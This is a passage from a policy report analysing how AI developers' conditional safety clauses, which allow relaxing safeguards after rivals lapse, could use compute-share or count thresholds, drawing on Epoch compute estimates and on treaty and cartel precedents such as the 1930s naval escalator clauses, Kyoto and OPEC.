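| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 20% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 12% |

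Suppose Anthropic adopted a threshold of one third of its rivals' compute. On the central estimates, a lapse by OpenAI would meet it and one by Google DeepMind would just miss. But if OpenAI's compute varied across its estimated range while the other figures stayed fixed, its share would be between 28% and 41%. The same calculation for DeepMind gives 23% to 43%. Both ranges include one third, so nobody could say with confidence whether a lapse by either company alone would allow Anthropic to relax its safeguards.

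Other cases are clear. SpaceXAI alone could not reach even 20%. If OpenAI and DeepMind both lapsed, they would meet a 45% threshold, because they would hold 49% even with both at the bottom of their ranges and the other two rivals at the top. Among these five companies, a developer could therefore apply a compute-share trigger today to cases far from the threshold, but could not reliably settle close ones.

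The ranges are wide because Epoch has to guess some of the inputs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses, but Google has not disclosed how much of its compute goes to DeepMind. Epoch thinks the share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch calls its estimate of the split "pretty rough".

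Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute. Epoch suggests several possible explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. Still, a safety clause should not depend on one competitor's estimate of another where possible.

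It is also debatable whether the developer or the cloud company is using the chips when Amazon or Microsoft runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch says this choice could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

The figures were more than eight months old when Epoch published them. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate it would have more than doubled by then. Other companies probably didn't all grow equally fast, so the shares calculated from these figures are probably out of date.

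D could make errors less dangerous by relaxing only if the low estimate of the lapsed rivals' share met its threshold. It could also replace exact shares with size classes and require two lapses, at least one by a large rival. If A and B counted as large, this rule would let D relax after the same six pairs of lapses as the double condition, plus the pair B and F, and nobody would have to distinguish 33% from 33.3%. Unlike the double condition, it would not let D relax if only the three smallest rivals lapsed.

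### Where compute is a poor guide

A company's compute can badly understate how capable its models are when it follows close behind the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) had matched the cyber ability that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. ChinaTalk attributes much of such followers' progress to the advantages of being behind. A company with a sixteenth of OpenAI's compute would add less than 2% to the total for the five American developers, so relaxing its safeguards would hardly affect a trigger weighted by compute.

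Zhipu's model is also open-weight, so others can run it on their own chips, which makes Zhipu's compute an even worse measure of the model's effect. Epoch estimates that the five leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, so there is plenty elsewhere. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 models on Hugging Face that developers had built from Alibaba's open Qwen models. If Alibaba had released a Qwen model without adequate safeguards, Alibaba's own compute would be a poor measure of how far it had spread.

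A lease can quickly change companies' shares of compute. In May 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting that compute as Anthropic's in the table cuts SpaceXAI's share of the five companies' total from 10% to 5% and raises Anthropic's from 19% to 24%. If SpaceXAI dropped its safeguards, Anthropic would be paying it up to $15 billion a year, which could help it buy more chips.

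Mergers are mostly a problem for clauses that count companies. Suppose D has the double condition, and B and C lapse and then merge. D now faces one lapsed rival with 45% of the compute, so the trigger is no longer met, although nothing has become safer. Splitting a company has the opposite effect. If A lapsed and moved its work into two subsidiaries with 20% and 15%, they would meet the double condition alone. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) studies how players can exploit a voting rule by appearing under several names. D can prevent both problems by counting companies under common control as one, unless they lapsed separately before merging, in which case they still count as two.

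A merger between a careful company and a lapsed one is harder to count. If A keeps its safeguards but buys F, which has none, D could count F's original 8%, the whole group's 43%, or only the chips that run F's models. The last seems right, but outsiders would find it very hard to measure.

Governments could also pool compute that belongs to many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China gathers much of its scattered compute into a single national project. This would turn several small rivals into one large one, so a count threshold might become harder to meet just as D's strongest rival appeared. So far this is only a scenario, and the national programmes Chan described to Congress in April aim mainly to bring AI into areas such as manufacturing and health care. A compute-share trigger would in principle handle a pooled project better, but a state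 could keep the project's size secret, and Epoch's figures for compute use don't yet cover Chinese developers.

### Capability, revenue or a list of names

Capability is closer to what D cares about, because a dangerous model is dangerous however few chips its developer has. Anyone can also test a released model. But it is hard to turn the results into a weight for each rival. On the index that Epoch AI uses to compare models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 159 to nearly 165, so the order of the two could easily be wrong. Even if it were right, D couldn't use it to work out how much more one company's lapse should count than the other's.

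Capability works better for deciding which rivals to include. D could include every company whose best model is within six or nine months of the leader's, then weight those companies by compute or count them equally. This would capture efficient followers that a compute requirement might exclude, but it would still miss a company that kept its best model private.

Market share is a suitable measure if the developer is worried about losing customers, and publicly traded companies have to publish audited accounts. But it gives little weight to rivals that charge little or nothing. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A free model that anybody could misuse might earn its developer almost nothing, so weighting by revenue would work worst for the kind of lapse that can do the most to spread a dangerous capability.

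A named list avoids these measurements. D could write that it will keep its safeguards until any two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have relaxed theirs, and everyone would know which companies count. But lists go out of date. A newcomer could overtake every company on the list, or a listed company could give up frontier research, and D would have to revise the clause under commercial pressure. Having an outside body update the list on fixed dates would be safer.

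### Who counts as a rival

Under any of these measures, D must still decide which companies to compare, and that choice can matter more than the threshold. OpenAI's clause sets no minimum size for a frontier developer, so a broad reading of the term would let OpenAI relax its safeguards after a lapse by any of dozens of companies, if the clause's other conditions were met. Anthropic limits the group by capability.

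A larger group makes a fixed count easier to reach. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of lapsing in a year, the chance of at least three lapses is about 0.9% with five rivals and 32% with 20. D could enlarge the group unintentionally by counting every company that has trained a model above a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some companies will train several of these models, but a threshold of three lapses would still become much easier to reach.

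Counting fewer rivals can be a problem for a compute-share threshold, because one rival's lapse may then be enough to meet it. If Anthropic counted only OpenAI and DeepMind as rivals, they would hold 52% and 48% of the relevant compute on Epoch's central estimates. A lapse by either would meet a 45% threshold, which none of Anthropic's four rivals could meet alone if all four were counted. A count of three would become impossible to meet with only two rivals.

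D also has to specify which total it uses to calculate the share. In the example, A holds 35% of the rivals' compute. If D has 15% of the compute of all six companies and includes itself in the total, A's share falls to just under 30%, and its lapse no longer meets a one-third threshold. With a still larger total, the threshold could be impossible to meet even if every rival lapsed. Epoch estimated the world's working AI compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. Anthropic's four rivals used about 4.9 million, or 31%. If Anthropic's clause required lapses by rivals with one third of the world's AI compute, Anthropic would have to keep its safeguards even after all four had lapsed.

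The lapsed share of compute can rise without another lapse, because the total can change. Suppose B has lapsed, with 25% of the rivals' compute, and D may relax once lapsed rivals hold one third. If A, which has 35%, then leaves the industry with its safeguards still in place, B's share rises to 38% and D may relax. D could prevent this by fixing the list of rivals and their total compute when the first rival lapses, and adding newcomers only at a scheduled review, but the weights might then be out of date by the time D used them.

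## How have treaties and cartels with such triggers fared?

Governments have written triggers of this kind into treaties since at least 1930, and oil producers have had to decide how long to tolerate each other's cheating. These cases show what organizations did under pressure when they had a right to stop restraining themselves. They are only analogies for AI developers, because states don't go out of business and a treaty is legally binding in a way that a company's own policy is not.

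### When one breach releases everyone

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the default rules for when a state may stop performing a treaty. Article 60, in the text published by the FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, deals with a material breach, which means that a state has repudiated a treaty without legal grounds or violated a provision essential to its purpose. For treaties with many parties, the article gives three responses:

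- The other parties, if they all agree, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or altogether.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself if a breach by one "radically changes the position of every party" as regards its remaining obligations.

The last of these, Article 60(2)(c), is a single-lapse trigger (k = 1) for a particular kind of treaty, of which disarmament is the usual example. If six neighbours agree to destroy their chemical weapons and one secretly keeps its own, the other five are all in danger, and none can protect itself by suspending the treaty only with the violator.

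Developers could apply the same test to a rival's lapse. F's open release of a model that helps people make a known pathogen would probably pass it, while A's decision to stop monitoring its internal models would not.

The convention also slows a state that wants to use the rule. The state must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. During a suspension, Article 72 forbids acts that would obstruct the treaty from resuming. Under a similar rule, a developer would be allowed to switch off a filter but not to publish its model's weights, because it could never take them back. OpenAI's clause has no waiting period and doesn't require the change to be reversible.

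States rarely rely on Article 60(2)(c) openly, partly because arms treaties usually have their own exit clauses, so there are few precedents to learn from. The article also applies only when a party breaks the treaty. AI developers mostly worry about rivals that never promised them anything, and the naval treaties of the 1930s are a better guide to that situation.

### The escalator clause of 1930

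In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused to join that part of the treaty, so the other three added Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause. A party could exceed its limits if it judged that new warship construction by any country outside the three materially affected its national security (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase.

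A single outsider was enough to meet the condition, and each state judged for itself whether it had been met. Nobody used the trigger for several years, although such a trigger seems almost certain to cause a cascade. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, a doctoral thesis based on British and American archives, describes how the French and Italian fleets outgrew the level Britain was comfortable with, until France had more submarines than Britain. Britain held back because it feared upsetting its balance with the United States and Japan. In the six-developer game, the developers still keeping their safeguards face the same choice after a first lapse, when carrying out the threat would hurt them more than ignoring the lapse.

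In July 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. It was concerned about an emergency in the Mediterranean and the more than 70 submarines that European navies were building or planning. The United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep the same tonnage, and Japan announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines to match. *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), an editorial in the New Zealand Herald, observed that a Mediterranean problem had now reached the Pacific.

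Japan mostly wanted submarines. The Americans objected when it proposed to use part of its destroyer allowance for them, and suggested that it invoke Article 21 separately. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records a meeting in Washington at which a Japanese diplomat said his government was prepared to do so, and pointed out that Britain had meanwhile used the clause again, for four cruisers. The Americans answered that Japan was the sole judge of its own security. Japan then invoked the clause to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines, according to *Naval Freedom*, a January 1937 news report on Papers Past. So a British decision about destroyers ended with Japan keeping more submarines. OpenAI's clause would rule out that kind of switch, since it confines any adjustment to the capability area where the rival lapsed.

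The order of events looks like a cascade with k = 1, but it is weak evidence of one, because the ships were old and the treaty expired at the end of 1936 anyway. The New Zealand Herald also doubted that Britain's destroyers were the real reason the United States and Japan acted, and thought the two were arming because of each other. If so, the clause gave them a legal opportunity to do what they already wanted.

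### Japan's secret battleships

Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of warships but no longer their number. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone if any signatory of the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept it by April 1, 1937. Japan, one of those signatories, stayed out, and its refusal alone raised the limit before any country had built a new battleship with larger guns.

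The new escalator clause, Article 25, was even easier to trigger than the old one. It applied if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a single ship over the limits. But a party that wanted to exceed the limits had to state exactly what it planned and consult the others to keep any increase as small as possible. Each party was free to act three months after the first notice, unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

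In 1937, according to the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5/851a*, Britain planned to ask Japan to do nothing that would lead others to invoke the clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

In February 1938, Time wrote of reports that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships. On February 5, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its plans and warned that, without explicit assurances that the reports were wrong, they would have to treat them as authentic, according to a chronology on ibiblio. Japan declined to tell them. Japanese naval circles said a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to *Navy Strength* on Papers Past.

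The treaty powers now had to decide whether Japan's refusal to answer was enough to invoke Article 25. The American secretary of state, Hull (1938), admitted in a March 8 telegram to London (*500.A15A5 Construction/127*) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and that using Article 25 was open to serious objection. He relied on the refusal itself, which he said definitely affected American security. Soon afterwards, in *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, Hull suggested telling the other parties that Japan's silence left "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

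Article 25 required an actual ship, or at least a decision to build one, but the governments that applied it did so on the basis of an unanswered question. A developer under competitive pressure may likewise treat a rival's silence as a lapse, whatever proof a clause requires.

The suspicion was right. Japan was building the first of its Yamato-class battleships, which Hall puts at 66,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit. Japan had denied such rumours in 1936. If the clause had required rigorous confirmation, as OpenAI's does, the three powers might have kept to the 35,000-ton limit for years while Japan finished the ships.

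### What the consultation achieved

The United States at first wanted no new limit, which alarmed the French. At a meeting in London in April 1938, they said that without a new ceiling the building would spread to the navies of continental Europe, and eventually to smaller ships, according to a telegram from the American ambassador, Kennedy (*500.A15A5 Construction/154*). The British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none.

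On June 30 the three powers agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons, an increase of 29%, and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938), the minister for the navy told Parliament that day that 45,000 was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which the three could agree. Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present, and it hoped the other European navies would do the same.

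The three months of talks therefore replaced a right to abandon the limit with a higher limit. None of the AI policies provides for similar talks. If A lapsed, B, C and D could in principle agree on a limit to how far they would relax their safeguards, but in the United States such an agreement among competitors would raise the antitrust problem described earlier.

The higher limit also spread to countries outside the dispute. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and it signed a similar protocol with Germany on the same day. The Soviet Union signed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938), and Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Hall explains that Britain so often passed pressure along in this way because it was the only power that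 belonged both to the group of ocean-going navies, with the United States and Japan, and to the group of European ones. A developer could be in the same position if it competed both with large closed laboratories and with companies that publish their models.

France tried to limit the spread by announcing that it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. One rival's lapse was still enough to trigger it, but far fewer rivals counted.

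### How much the naval clauses explain

Hall thinks the agreements of the later 1930s had no effect on what their signatories did, because the signatories had written them to permit whatever they wanted to do. On that view, the escalator clause did not cause the naval race, and the 45,000-ton limit did little to restrain it. Britain suspended the treaty when war broke out in September 1939.

He is also relieved that no treaty had fixed the size of the democracies' fleets while the aggressors were free to build. He suspects that such a treaty, even with an escalator clause, could have seriously delayed the democracies' rearmament. This is the most serious argument against a high threshold. If the rival that lapses is preparing for war, falling behind it can be a disaster, so no rule should make a country wait for two more states to lapse before it responds.

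The naval treaties are the closest case here to the AI industry. There were only a few competitors, the technology was expensive and advancing, and nobody could inspect the state that worried everyone. Two differences suggest that such an agreement would be harder in AI. Hall notes that warships were easy to measure and difficult to hide, yet Japan hid the Yamato class, and its 1920s cruisers reportedly weighed 3,000 tons more than the 10,000 it had declared. A company can hide an unreleased model far more easily. Battleships also took years to build, so three months of talks did the treaty powers little harm, but three months is about the usual gap between leading American AI companies.

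### Thresholds for ending a treaty and for starting one

Under Article XV of the Genocide Convention, the treaty ceases to be in force if withdrawals leave it with fewer than sixteen parties. One party's departure therefore cannot end the treaty when it has more than sixteen.

This threshold counts the states that remain, so the number of departures it tolerates grows with the membership. The convention came into force with twenty ratifications, and with that many parties it would have survived four departures and ended with the fifth. With 150 parties, it would end only after 135 departures. A developer's clause could work the same way, keeping its safeguards in place as long as at least three companies, including the developer, still had theirs. The clause's k would then rise automatically as new companies reached the frontier.

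The convention now has more than 150 parties and has never come near its threshold, but Article XV probably has little to do with that. A state gains no commercial or military lead over its neighbours by being free to commit genocide, so another state's departure gives it no reason to leave. The article also doesn't prevent a state from leaving by itself, which it can do at the end of any five-year period if it gives six months' notice. Both Article XV and a count threshold for D depend on how many parties leave, but Article XV determines what happens to the states that stay, whereas the threshold would determine when D itself may relax.

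Far more treaties have a threshold for entry, which is easy to confuse with a trigger of this kind. An entry threshold determines how many states must join before the obligations begin, but not what happens if some of them later leave. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties has fallen below the number it needed to start, unless the treaty says otherwise.

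The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases is the best-known example of a two-part threshold for entry into force. Article 25 required at least 55 parties to ratify, including enough of the industrialized countries listed in an annex to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced 36.1% of those emissions, the European Union 24.2%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Australia 2.1%.

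| Who has refused | Share still available | Margin above 55% | Who could then block the treaty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 45 points | Nobody |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9 points | Russia, or the EU acting together |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 points | Russia, Japan, or the EU acting together |

Even the largest emitter could not have stopped the Kyoto Protocol by itself. But after the United States refused to ratify in 2001 and Australia followed, any large participant that remained could block it. The EU and Japan ratified in 2002, and Iceland became the 55th party that year, which met the first condition. Its entry into force then depended on Russia, which ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

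Russia made use of its position. When the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization in May 2004, President Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. The rule also still counted Russia's emissions from 1990, when Soviet industry was running, although they had since fallen by roughly a third. A compute-share threshold with a fixed base year could likewise leave a decisive vote with a company that had fallen behind.

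Kyoto's double condition for entry into force made restraint harder to begin, and Russia could delay it by doing nothing. A double condition for relaxing safeguards would instead make restraint harder to end. If D may relax only when two rivals have lapsed and the lapsed rivals hold a third of the compute, a large company can keep D's safeguards in place by keeping its own. Kyoto is therefore good evidence about how a weighted rule distributes power, but almost no evidence about whether a high threshold stops a cascade. The protocol stayed in force for the other parties after Canada's withdrawal took effect in December 2012, but not because of any threshold.

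### How long Saudi Arabia waited

Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, agreed in the early 1980s to limit output to keep the price up. Each could earn more by quietly selling above its quota while the others kept to theirs, and several did. Saudi Arabia acted as the swing producer, cutting its own output as much as needed to support the price.

Saudi Arabia had no written trigger for when to stop holding back output. Its production fell from about 9.8 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.4 million in 1985, and was lower still in the summer of 1985. It then linked its prices to what refiners could get for their products, which guaranteed it buyers, and its output rose to about 4.9 million barrels a day in 1986. The average price of oil imported into the United States fell from about $27 a barrel to about $14.

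In this report's terms, Saudi Arabia was a holder with a high threshold and no limit on its waiting cost. Its tolerance kept the arrangement going for several years but also taught the other members that they could cheat without being punished. It gave up because of its losses, not because a particular number of members had cheated. The oil price then collapsed within months.

Cheating was only part of the reason for Saudi Arabia's losses. The price rises of the 1970s had led consumers to use less oil, and new fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico were adding to supply. Most producers there had never promised OPEC to limit their output, and none had broken such a promise. Saudi Arabia would have had to cut its output even if every OPEC member had kept to its quota, though not by as much.

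Another important difference is that D has nothing like Saudi Arabia's millions of barrels a day of idle capacity, which let it punish the others at once and do them real damage. Waiting had not weakened the Saudi threat, since every barrel the country didn't sell added to the capacity it could bring back. The longer D waits, the further it falls behind, and the less its rivals have to fear when it relaxes its safeguards. OPEC's restraint also raised prices for the public, while the restraint of AI developers is supposed to protect it, so the collapse of one cartel was good news for most people, but a collapse of safeguards would not be.

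### One exit that others followed and one that they did not

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states have joined, bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Article X lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other members have never settled whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

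South Korea and Japan could easily have argued that a nuclear-armed neighbour was an extraordinary event, but both stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No other state withdrew in the two decades after North Korea did.

Russia never joined the 1997 anti-personnel mine treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it, because the threat from Russia and its ally Belarus had grown since the invasion of Ukraine. Finland said in April that it planned to leave too. The three Baltic states filed their withdrawals on the same day in June, and Finland and Poland followed later that summer. The treaty requires six months' notice, so all five were out by the end of February 2026.

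Both treaties let each state decide whether to withdraw. Article 20 of the mine treaty requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons fully, but neither it nor Article X sets a minimum number of violators. In principle, one dangerous neighbour was enough in each case. The rules were too similar to account for such different outcomes.

Other differences explain it better. Mines are cheap, and an army can lay them within weeks. A nuclear weapon takes years and a lot of money to build, and a state that tried would risk sanctions and perhaps an attack. The United States had also promised to defend South Korea and Japan, which gave them much of the protection they would have gained from their own bomb. Finland and its neighbours had a similar promise through NATO, but they wanted to stop an invasion at the border rather than wait for allies to help retake the land.

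The mine withdrawals were also probably not a cascade. The five governments were all reacting to Russia and planned their exits at about the same time, whereas in a cascade Estonia would have left because Latvia had. This looks much more like the shock years in the earlier calculation, when pressure on the whole industry makes several companies lapse together. A rule of k = 3 would hardly have helped, since each of the five could have pointed to four others that were leaving. The joint announcement may have made leaving easier for each of them, because none would face the criticism alone. More than 150 other parties, most of them far from Russia, stayed in.

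Russia had never accepted the ban, so its conduct was not a lapse in the ordinary sense either. Finland and Poland knew their large neighbour was outside the treaty when they joined in 2012, but they later came to see it as more dangerous. D might similarly put up with a careless rival for years while the rival's models are weak, then want to relax its own safeguards when those models become strong, even though no company has changed its safeguards.

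Comparing these treaties by their triggers is also difficult because states choose triggers to fit the problem. They insist on an easy exit when they fear that one rival could endanger them, as the naval powers did in 1930 and 1936. They can accept a collective threshold when another state's departure would do little to hurt them, as with the Genocide Convention. Treaties with single-party triggers would therefore tend to break down more often even if the triggers themselves did no harm. If AI developers choose their clauses for similar reasons, the companies with the closest and least trusted rivals will insist on k = 1.
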